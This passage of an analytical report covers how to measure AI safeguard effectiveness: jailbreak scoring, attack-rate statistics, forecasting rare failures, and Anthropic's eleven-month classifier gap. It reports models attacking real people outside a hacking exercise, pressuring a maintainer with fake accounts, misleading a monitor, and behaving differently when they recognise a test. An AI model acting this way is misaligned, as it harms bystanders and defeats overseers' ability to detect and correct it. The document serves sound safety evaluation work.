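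How much a successful bypass unlocks also matters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates minor jailbreaks, which unblock requests that were probably harmless anyway, from narrow harmful ones, which unblock one specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviors. Suppose a project needs answers to 20 blocked questions. An attacker would have to find a universal jailbreak that covers them all only once. If each question instead needs its own bypass, and each bypass takes ten hours, the attacker needs 200 hours, plus more time to replace any bypass the developer fixes.

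In June 2026, a bypass that Anthropic considered minor had large consequences. Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. When the US government learned of this, it put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. The safeguard failure gave attackers almost nothing new, since Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

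Anthropic now wants to score jailbreaks on four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

An attack success rate that ignores these differences adds trivial bypasses to dangerous ones.

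Anthropic said that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30. The announcement doesn't give the number of testers or the hours they spent, so readers can't estimate how often testers would find one. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success would put the upper bound on that rate at one per 1,000 hours, while 30 hours would put it at one per ten. Readers would need the same information to interpret the summaries of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which state that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

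### The UK AISI test of Mythos 5

Testers can also look for harm from the model itself by giving it a difficult task and watching how it tries to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, did this unintentionally in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To see how much the models could do, UK AISI gave them access to the real internet and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

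In ten of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organizations outside the exercise. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

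According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. A run that went wrong could make later runs more likely to go wrong, so the true uncertainty is larger.

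GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside the exercise in one of 35 runs. The other five models never did, but they had only 44 runs in total, an average of about nine each. A model that stayed within the exercise in all nine runs could still act outside it up to 28% of the time, which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5.

The 21% shows how often the model's training failed to restrain it in one unusual setting. It is not the failure rate of the safeguards that protect the public, because UK AISI had removed the main one. Anthropic estimates that the classifiers on Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied most closely in its own hacking tests.

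### Carrying a test rate into deployment

If each try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Even a safeguard with only a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on each try has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
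| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The success rate per try therefore differs from 1 − s, the share of harms that get through. If one try in 1,000 succeeds and a typical attacker tries 100 times, 9.5% of attackers get through.

This is also why limits on repeated attempts are worth having. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Suppose a different bypass, with truly dangerous results, still worked 1% of the time. An attacker who could retry 100 times would have a 63% chance of success. If the developer banned the account after ten blocked requests, the chance would fall to just under 10%, unless the attacker could easily open new accounts.

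Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of one in 1,000 might mean that every request has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting through, or that one request always works and the other 999 never do. An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and a 0.1% chance in the second. But in the second case, if anyone finds the request that always works and posts it online, everyone who copies it will succeed.

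Developers also use several safeguards at once, and multiplying their failure rates can be badly wrong. If a model misbehaves in 20% of runs and a monitor misses 10% of misbehavior overall, 2% of runs contain uncaught misbehavior only if the monitor catches this model's misbehavior as reliably as any other. If it missed half of this model's misbehavior, the figure would be 10%. The same reasoning can contribute to both failures. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 treated real targets as simulated in its written reasoning, which also misled a monitor. Testers should attack the whole set of safeguards together whenever they can, as well as one at a time.

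### Forecasting behavior too rare to see in a test

A model may handle billions of requests a day, while a test may contain only a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate failures at the larger scale even if the test finds none.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on the variation in a model's answers to the same request. The "elicitation probability" of a request is the chance that an answer to it shows a particular behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If the model gives those instructions once in 1,000 answers and refuses the rest of the time, the elicitation probability is 0.1%. An ordinary test samples one answer, so it would almost always record a zero. Jones and colleagues instead measure the probability by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to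 produce a specified harmful answer.

At deployment, most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the aim is to predict how high these will go. The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Among the highest-scoring requests, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score increases. If Q(n) is the score that one request in n exceeds, then

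ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n. They based the choice of score on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

The pattern is easier to see if we write the elicitation probability as 10^(−k). Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, k shrinks by the same proportion. If the best request in 100 works one time in 10,000 (k = 4) and the best in 1,000 works one time in 1,000 (k = 3), k has shrunk by a quarter. For the best request in 10,000, k should then be 2.25, or about one success in 180 tries. For the best in 100,000, it should be about 1.7, or one in 49.

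A developer that sent each of its 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see no safeguard failures. But among 100,000 requests of the same kind, we should expect one that gets past the safeguards about 2% of the time. Someone who found that request and sent it 49 times would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

Even if no single request is that effective, many weak ones can together make a failure likely. The chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all requests, where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of request i. The earlier formula is the special case where every pᵢ is the same.

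To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used a small set of requests to predict how well the most effective request in a much larger set would work. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

Across all the set sizes and models in that part of the study, the share was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the highest. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they make a developer overconfident.

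Most of these tests measured the chance of one specified harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but misses other answers that would be just as useful to an attacker. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best request would work more than half the time.

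The method also works for a model's own harmful choices. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when the probability had stayed below 50% throughout the small test, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does as an agent.

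The largest deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, so that the researchers could check the answers. Forecasting billions of requests from a thousand would mean extrapolating much further. The study also assumed that deployment requests would resemble test requests. Attackers who study each refusal and adjust their next request violate that assumption, so a forecast of failures is likely to be too low against them.

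### Estimating how many flaws remain

When testers find flaws, the overlap between their findings is evidence about the flaws they haven't found. If nearly every success uses a method that several testers had already discovered, testers have probably found the easy flaws, but if each success uses a new method, there are probably many more to find.

The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number. Alan Turing suggested the idea, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If testers report n successful bypasses, and f₁ of the flaws behind them appear in only one report, the chance that the next success will use an unknown flaw is about

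f₁ / n

To see why, imagine that any one of the n reports arrived last. It would have revealed a new flaw only if no other report described that flaw, which is true of f₁ of the reports.

Suppose testers report 50 successful bypasses that use 20 different flaws, eight of which appear only once. The chance that the next success will use an unknown flaw is 8/50, or 16%. If one try in 1,000 succeeded before, fixing all 20 flaws should lower the success rate to about one in 6,250. In practice it would probably fall less, because testers who can no longer use their favorite methods will look for others.

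This is an estimate of how often the unknown flaws would come up in testing. It doesn't measure how many there are or how severe they are, and a universal jailbreak could easily be among those that come up least often.

The estimate also depends on how the developer collects reports. If testers share their methods, the same flaws will appear repeatedly, and the estimate will be too low. If a developer rewards only the first person to report each flaw, others have little reason to report it. Every flaw will then appear once, and the formula will give 100% however thorough the search has been. Anthropic has opened a public program for reporting possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. A program like that could support a Good–Turing estimate if it recorded duplicate reports and who found each flaw independently.

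### When testers succeed and the record stays empty

Red-team results are most useful when a reviewer combines them with the incident record. If testers can defeat a safeguard within hours and real attempts are common, serious incidents should follow. If none do, the safeguard alone can't explain their absence.

Suppose testers get past a safeguard 30% of the time, and real attackers are about as capable. Suppose also that there are 100 attempts a year, as in the earlier examples, that each would have a one-in-ten chance of causing harm without a safeguard, and that half of harmful incidents are detected. We would then expect 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 recorded incidents a year. The chance of recording none is 22%, so a developer with no recorded incidents may have been lucky. With 1,000 attempts, we would expect 15 recorded incidents, and the chance of recording none would be about three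 in ten million.

If the year still passed with no recorded incidents, a developer that believed there had been 1,000 attempts would have to look to the other explanations for the lack of incidents, or conclude that the attackers were less skilled than the testers.

The reviewer can also use the test result to put a limit on the threat. By the rule of three, an empty year is compatible with an R of up to about 3, so

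A × c × d ≤ 3 / (1 − s)

The left-hand side is the number of incidents that would have entered the record without a safeguard. If the safeguard lets 30% of harms through, that number can't have been much more than ten, but if it lets only 1% through, the number could have been as high as 300. We therefore learn more about the threat from an empty record when the safeguard is weak. When the safeguard is strong, the red-team result shows that it could have stopped many attacks, but not that any attacks occurred.

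The same reasoning applies to Mythos 5. In August 2026, UK AISI had no clear indication of similar behavior outside testing, although Fable 5 had been publicly available since the beginning of July. Fable 5's classifiers may have prevented it, or few people may give a model days to work on a hacking task with open internet access. The behavior may also have gone unnoticed, as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 incident did for seven months.

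### Testers, real attackers and better tools

Testers may be better or worse at defeating safeguards than real attackers. Testers are often experts, may know how the safeguards work, and don't risk arrest. But a real attacker may have a year instead of a week, and may care much more about success. Developers can partly account for these differences by reporting results separately for novices and experts, and by letting some testers continue for much longer than others. If a safeguard holds against experts with inside information, novices are unlikely to defeat it without help, but a test with only novices is weak evidence about experts.

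The results of testing the model itself depend as much on the tasks as on the testers. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some of UK AISI's instructions mistakenly prohibited the only intended route to the solution. Mythos 5 received such instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of them.

A reviewer can adjust for this if they know how common each kind of task is in real use. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 70% of impossible tasks and 1% of possible ones. If half of the test tasks are impossible, it will break the rules in about 36% of test tasks. If one real task in 100 is impossible, it will break them in about 1.7% of real tasks. At a million tasks a day, that would still be about 17,000 violations daily.

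Red-team results also go out of date as attackers get better tools. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 10,000 tries and an attacker has time for 100, which gives a 1% chance of success. If new software makes each try ten times as effective and lets the attacker make ten times as many, the chance rises to 63%. A developer can respond by regularly repeating its tests with the newest attack tools and retraining its classifiers when they fail, but this doesn't help with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

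Automated testing can make those repeats cheaper. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on a stronger attacking model or on many more tries by a cheaper one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, not much better than the 54% they would have got by always picking the option that was more often correct. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

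### What a zero in a test means

A test that finds no failures is better evidence than a year without incidents, because the number of attempts is known and somebody checked the results, but it covers only the situations the testers thought of. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that Mythos 5 might attack real systems. The company had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real, so more runs of its existing tests would not have helped. It has since added such an exercise.

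Testers can learn more from a test that finds no failures if they also record how far each attempt got. UK AISI found no case in which a model sabotaged research without prompting, so that test did not distinguish between the models. When it tested whether they would continue sabotage attempts, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did.

After the July incident, UK AISI researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behavior was. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight models went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. They also read the models' written reasoning to find out why the models sometimes stopped.

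| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

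Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks, but mostly failed to deliver them because of barriers it couldn't get past. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might overcome those barriers, so its zero is like the clean record of a developer whose model is too weak to cause harm.

OpenAI's later models attacked more often, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also found. Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5.

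### Better behavior or recognition of the test

Anthropic and UK AISI interpret that improvement differently. Anthropic thinks changes in training may be responsible. It found that biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task, had generally declined across its released models. In a separate test, adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced it. But Anthropic could not find a single cause of the original problem.

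Järviniemi and colleagues accept that the newer models attacked less often, but can't tell whether the models are better behaved, better at recognizing tests, or both. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. This was much more common in the newer Anthropic models, and recognizing a test generally led models not to attack.

We can work out how much recognition would be needed to explain the results by itself. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of tests, always behaves well when it does, and otherwise misbehaves at some rate x. If it recognizes tempting and untempting tests equally often, the observed rate is

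x × (1 − r)

Mythos 5.1 attacked in only 0.3% of runs. If its underlying attack rate were the same as Mythos 5's, about 60%, it would have to have recognized 99.5% of the tests as tests. It could have recognized fewer, though still about 60%, if those were mainly the tests in which it would otherwise have attacked. Recognition would therefore have to be very common to explain the whole improvement, but less of it could still hide a serious problem. If Mythos 5.1 recognized 90% of the tests, its attack rate in the rest would be 3%, ten times the published figure.

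Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal how often it recognizes a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity and found that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Anthropic now uses such tools to look for cases where recognition affected what a model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong writer cheema (2026) notes that the company linked recognition to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

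A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use if it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be too high as an estimate for real use. In Anthropic's own simulation, Mythos 5 took harmful actions about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. These two models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer in UK AISI's simulation, so neither their 30% nor their 1% figure is a reliable estimate for real use.

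A model's statement that nothing is real is a poor excuse, however, since Mythos 5 said the same about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually agreed that an attack would harm somebody, but when allowed to continue the task, it attacked in every run. A safety test that only asked questions would therefore have missed the attacks. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

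To tell whether a low rate of harmful action comes from better training or from the model recognizing the test, testers could run the same tasks with more and fewer signs of a test and compare the rates. If the rate stays low as the signs are removed, better training becomes the more likely explanation. Developers could also look for similar tasks in logs of real use, where there are fewer signs of a test. This may not remove the problem completely, because some models' outputs describe real situations as simulations.

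## Comparing outcomes with and without the safeguard

Red-teaming measures how often people can defeat a safeguard, but a developer also wants to know how much harm the safeguard prevents in real use. To find out, the developer has to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the safeguard, all else being the same. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the developer needs a substitute for it.

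### Two potential outcomes

Statisticians give each attempt two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome with the safeguard on, and Y(0) is the outcome with it off. Each equals 1 if the attempt leads to serious harm and 0 if it doesn't. The safeguard's effect on the attempt is Y(0) − Y(1), but the developer sees only one of the two numbers, because the safeguard was either on or off.

Suppose 100 people try to cause harm with a protected model. Ten would succeed without the safeguard, which stops nine of them.

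| Type of attempt | Y(0) | Y(1) | Number | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails either way | 0 | 0 | 90 | No harm |
| Succeeds only without the safeguard | 1 | 0 | 9 | No harm |
| Succeeds either way | 1 | 1 | 1 | Harm |

The developer sees 99 failed attempts. Its logs may show that the safeguard blocked all of them, but not which nine would have succeeded without it.

Averages are easier to estimate than individual effects, because a developer can compare a group that had the safeguard with a group that didn't. If E stands for the average over a group, the difference between the groups is

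E[Y(0) | off] − E[Y(1) | on] = (E[Y(0) | off] − E[Y(1) | off]) + (E[Y(1) | off] − E[Y(1) | on])

The first bracket on the right is the safeguard's average effect on the people who went without it. The second is bias, the difference that would have existed even if both groups had been protected. This bias makes the safeguard look better than it is if the unprotected group contains more attackers, and worse if it contains fewer.

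### Withholding the safeguard at random

Random assignment removes this bias on average. A developer could switch a classifier off for randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. Because the selection doesn't depend on what users intend, both groups should contain about the same share of attackers.

Randomly withholding a safeguard from some users suits harms that are common, mild and reversible, such as spam. Suppose one user in 10,000 sends spam when a spam classifier is withheld, and half as many do when it is in place. By a standard calculation, the developer would need about 470,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

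Even this design can mislead if people move between the groups. Suppose each group starts with 50 spammers who run one campaign each, and campaigns succeed 10% of the time without the classifier and 5% of the time with it. If half of the spammers in the protected group open new accounts that fall in the unprotected group, the developer will find 7.5 successful campaigns there on average and 1.25 in the protected group. The classifier will seem to stop 83% of the harm, when it stops 50%.

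Randomly withholding a safeguard is unacceptable when the possible harm is catastrophic. The developer would be giving strangers access to a dangerous model without the safeguard and waiting to see whether anyone died. Most victims would be bystanders who had never agreed to take part.

A trial small enough to be safe would almost certainly record no catastrophes in either group, so it could not show whether the classifier prevents them. Suppose one user in 10 million would attack, with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing stopped them. The unprotected group would need 300 million users before the developer could expect three catastrophes.

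A developer can give an extra safeguard to a random subset of users while everyone keeps the existing ones, and measure a step that comes before the harm. For example, it could count how many users continue a suspicious project after a first refusal. How much the result shows about real harm depends on how closely that step is linked to it.

### Removing the safeguard in a closed test

In a closed test, researchers can give a model the same task with and without the safeguard, without putting anyone outside at risk. This comes closer than any other design to observing both potential outcomes, because researchers can reset a model between runs, which they can't do with a person. They need to repeat the test many times because a model's answers vary by chance.

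Closed tests suit severe harms when the danger comes from information, or from actions that a simulation can contain. The simulation has to actually contain those actions, but in its July 2026 exercise, UK AISI switched off the hacking classifiers and left the models connected to the real internet.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes a trial of this kind, in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet, though every plan contained critical failures. The difference of 38 percentage points is the model's uplift without safeguards. Measuring how much the safeguards reduce that uplift would require a third group that used the model with its safeguards on. If that group scored 27%, the safeguards would have removed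 36 of the 38 points, or about 95%.

Some safeguards are hard to remove without changing the model in other ways. Researchers can switch off a classifier and leave the model as it was, but to undo refusal training they have to train a different version. Anthropic found that a version of Opus with reduced refusals hallucinated slightly more than the ordinary model and showed modestly more signs of deception and sabotage-related intent. Extra mistakes may also make such a version less useful to an attacker, so the comparison could understate how much harm the safeguards prevent.

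The larger problem is that a closed test has no real attackers, so it can't measure A, the number of attempts. It can measure c, the chance that an attempt would cause harm without a safeguard, and s, the share of harms the safeguard stops. But the amount of harm prevented also depends on A, and it is zero in a year when nobody attacks, even if the safeguard removes 95% of uplift.

### Replaying past traffic

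A developer can replay real traffic by sending logged exchanges through a safeguard that wasn't running at the time and counting how many it would have blocked, as Anthropic did when it ran transcripts of its hacking incidents through several monitors. A replay is inexpensive, puts nobody at risk, and works well for choosing between two versions of a classifier. It suits harms that are visible in the text of an exchange, but it is much less useful for testing safeguards against someone who spreads a project over innocent-looking questions to several companies' models.

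The logged users never encountered the safeguard, so a replay can't show how they would have reacted to it. Suppose a log contains a project with 20 harmful requests, and the new classifier blocks 80% of them. In the replay, the user gets four answers. But if the user would have tried up to five times for each answer, and each try had an independent 20% chance of success, they would have got about 13. A replay can also overestimate the number of answers, because some people give up after one refusal, and the replay still includes their later requests.

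A blocked exchange does not necessarily mean that the safeguard prevented harm. Most blocked exchanges may be false alarms, and most of the rest may come from people whose plans would have failed anyway. Those attempts would cause no harm with or without the safeguard, so Y(0) and Y(1) are both zero.

### Introducing the safeguard in stages

Developers often introduce a safeguard in one place before another, which allows a comparison called difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer starts checking identities in country A on July 1 and plans to do the same in country B the following January. The countries have equal numbers of users, and the table shows recorded scams per million users.

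| | January–June | July–December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (checks from July) | 40 | 24 | −16 |
| Country B (no checks yet) | 30 | 36 | +6 |

Looking only at country A, the developer would conclude that the checks prevented 16 scams per million users. But scams were rising in country B, so they would probably have risen in country A too. Subtracting B's change from A's gives

(24 − 40) − (36 − 30) = −22

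Without the checks, country A would have had 46 scams per million users, so the checks prevented 22 of them, or 48%.

This comparison assumes that scams in the two countries would have followed parallel trends without the checks, which the developer can partly test by looking at earlier periods. The developer also has to decide whether "parallel" means growing by the same number or by the same percentage. If scams in A would have grown by the same percentage as in B, A would have reached 48, and the checks prevented half of those.

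Displacement makes the estimate too high. Suppose the checks drove some scammers from A to B, where they carried out four scams per million users. Without the checks, B would have had 32 scams per million users, so A would have had 42. The checks prevented 18 of those in A, but four happened in B instead, so the net benefit was 14 rather than the estimated 22.

A change in detection can instead make a safeguard look less effective than it was. If the identity checks also made scams easier to trace, and the detection rate rose from 50% to 80% in A but stayed at 50% in B, then actual scams fell from 80 to 30 in A and rose from 60 to 72 in B. In that case, the checks prevented about two-thirds of scams in A, rather than the half calculated from detected scams.

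The method suits fraud, spam, account theft and other harms that occur often enough to have a trend. For catastrophes, all four numbers in the table would probably be zero, so the estimated effect would be zero however good the safeguard was.

In practice, developers also tend to introduce safeguards where the risk is greater. Since May 2025, Anthropic has put its biological classifiers on its more capable models first. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had them, while Haiku 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4 did not. Comparing harm from the two groups would mix the effect of the classifiers with the effect of capability, and the unprotected models could easily cause less harm because they are less capable.

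### Natural experiments

Sometimes a safeguard is accidentally turned off for some users. A classifier may crash for an afternoon, or a configuration error may exempt one region. If the accident is unrelated to who was using the model, comparing outcomes with and without the safeguard can be almost as good as running a randomized experiment.

Suppose a classifier that blocks requests for malware fails for six hours, and the model answers 300 such requests instead of the usual ten. If the number of requests was normal, the classifier usually stops about 97% of them. But if people learned that the classifier was down, more of them may have asked for malware, so the developer should count requests as well as answers, which is possible only if its logging kept working.

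Exemptions are much harder to interpret than natural experiments because the developer chooses who gets them. Anthropic's February report describes a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers and a few hundred other exempt users, apart from government users with security clearances. Anthropic vets exempt users by hand. We expect them to ask many more sensitive questions than other users and to include far fewer attackers.

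Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger blocking classifiers and Mythos 5 is available only to selected users. Suppose that selection makes attackers 100 times rarer among Mythos 5 users, and that Fable 5's classifiers stop 99% of harms. Both models would then have the same rate of harm per user, and a reviewer who ignored the selection would wrongly conclude that the classifiers did nothing.

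### Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap

The best-documented natural experiment with a safeguard against catastrophic misuse happened by mistake. Anthropic first released models with biological classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers didn't cover its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models without the classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic didn't notice the gap for eleven months, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also points out.

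The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the classifiers' blocking and their logging, so nobody received alerts about the traffic. The only way to find out what people had asked was to go back to the raw transcripts.

Access was not tightly controlled either. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, who could probably have got a job at one, for example as a red-teamer. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

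To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written on the platforms during the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

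This review is weakest on the red-teaming traffic. Anthropic thought an attacker might use a red-teaming job as cover, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Finding nothing concerning in those 30 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with as many as about 34 concerning transcripts among the 378. Reading all of them might not settle whether any came from an attacker, because an attacker with that job would ask the same questions as an honest colleague.

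Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. In February, Anthropic had argued that a novice building a biological weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, though it said it wasn't confident about this. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that even a single conversation could help substantially, since an attacker might be stuck on only one or a few problems.

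### What 50,000 people can show

Suppose the review would have caught all real misuse. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 50,000 people puts the share of would-be attackers below 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000. If it would have caught only half the misuse, the limit doubles to 12 in 100,000.

It is better to calculate the limit per person than per exchange, because the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, and repeated exchanges with an honest person are not separate chances to meet an attacker. A developer who divided by all 133 million exchanges would get a limit of about 2 in 100 million, which sounds far more impressive but treats every exchange as a separate chance.

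Six in 100,000 is a very loose limit for this kind of threat. If the contractors were typical of the world's eight billion people, that limit would allow for almost half a million would-be attackers. The real share is unknown, but Mowshowitz argues that very few people want to carry out such attacks even in theory. The biology cases Anthropic published in September can't be used to estimate the share, because it isn't clear that any of those scientists meant harm.

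The table shows how likely the review was to find nobody, for different shares of would-be attackers.

| Would-be attackers | Expected among 50,000 people | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.005 | 99.5% |

If one person in 10 million is a would-be attacker, we would expect 0.005 attackers among the contractors. If each has a 10% chance of success, we would expect 0.0005 serious incidents, or one in every 2,000 gaps like this, and even a perfect classifier could not have prevented more than that on average.

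The gap is therefore very weak evidence about the classifier's value. A serious incident was unlikely among 50,000 people with or without the classifier, so the fact that Anthropic ran without it for eleven months and nothing happened doesn't show that it is unnecessary. At the same rates, a service with 300 million users would have 30 would-be attackers and three serious incidents, and a classifier that stopped 99% of those would be extremely valuable.

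The contractors also didn't know the classifiers were off. Some may have behaved well because they assumed Anthropic was watching, so much of the deterrence probably remained even though the classifiers weren't blocking anything. Attackers outside the company didn't know about the gap either, so they had no reason to apply for these jobs. If the gap had become public while it was still open, the share of attackers among new contractors might have risen sharply.

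In a smaller incident, people did seek out access. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using its models directly. According to The Next Web, the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers blocking requests. People who break rules to reach a model are more likely to misuse it than a typical contractor, but only a few were involved. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that they used the model for biological weapons and would worry far more about distillation.

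### A quiet record with the safeguard off

The gap is much better evidence that a safeguard can be missing while no attacks are recorded. Throughout those eleven months, Anthropic could have pointed to its classifiers and to the absence of any known biological attack, but the classifiers could not have been why this group of users carried out no known attack.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that it expected its output classifiers to be down only rarely, and that it would treat any such period as worse than one when a universal jailbreak was available. At that time, the gap had already been open for about nine months. Anthropic has since corrected the report's risk rating.

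Even a small gap can matter if the safeguard is otherwise very good. If a share u of attempts happens where the safeguard is off, the share of harms that gets through is

u + (1 − u)(1 − s)

A safeguard that stops 99% of harmful attempts and has no gaps lets 1% through. If 1% of attempts fall in a gap where the safeguard isn't running, about 2% get through, and if 10% do, about 11% get through. In the 10% case, improving the safeguard from 99% to 99.9% would hardly help, because nearly all the harm comes through the gap. Mowshowitz similarly says that if someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a jailbreak.

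Before estimating how well a safeguard works, a reviewer should therefore check where it was running. Anthropic already had a way to do this in February. It regularly sent identical test prompts to its models on its own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and verified that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. But it hadn't thought of the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. A few test prompts from an ordinary contractor's account would probably have exposed the gap within days.

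A developer can't test a route it has forgotten, but it could look for one by comparing the number of exchanges its classifiers processed with the total in its billing or computing records, which should cover every use of a model. If the classifiers processed, for example, 133 million fewer, the developer should investigate the gap.

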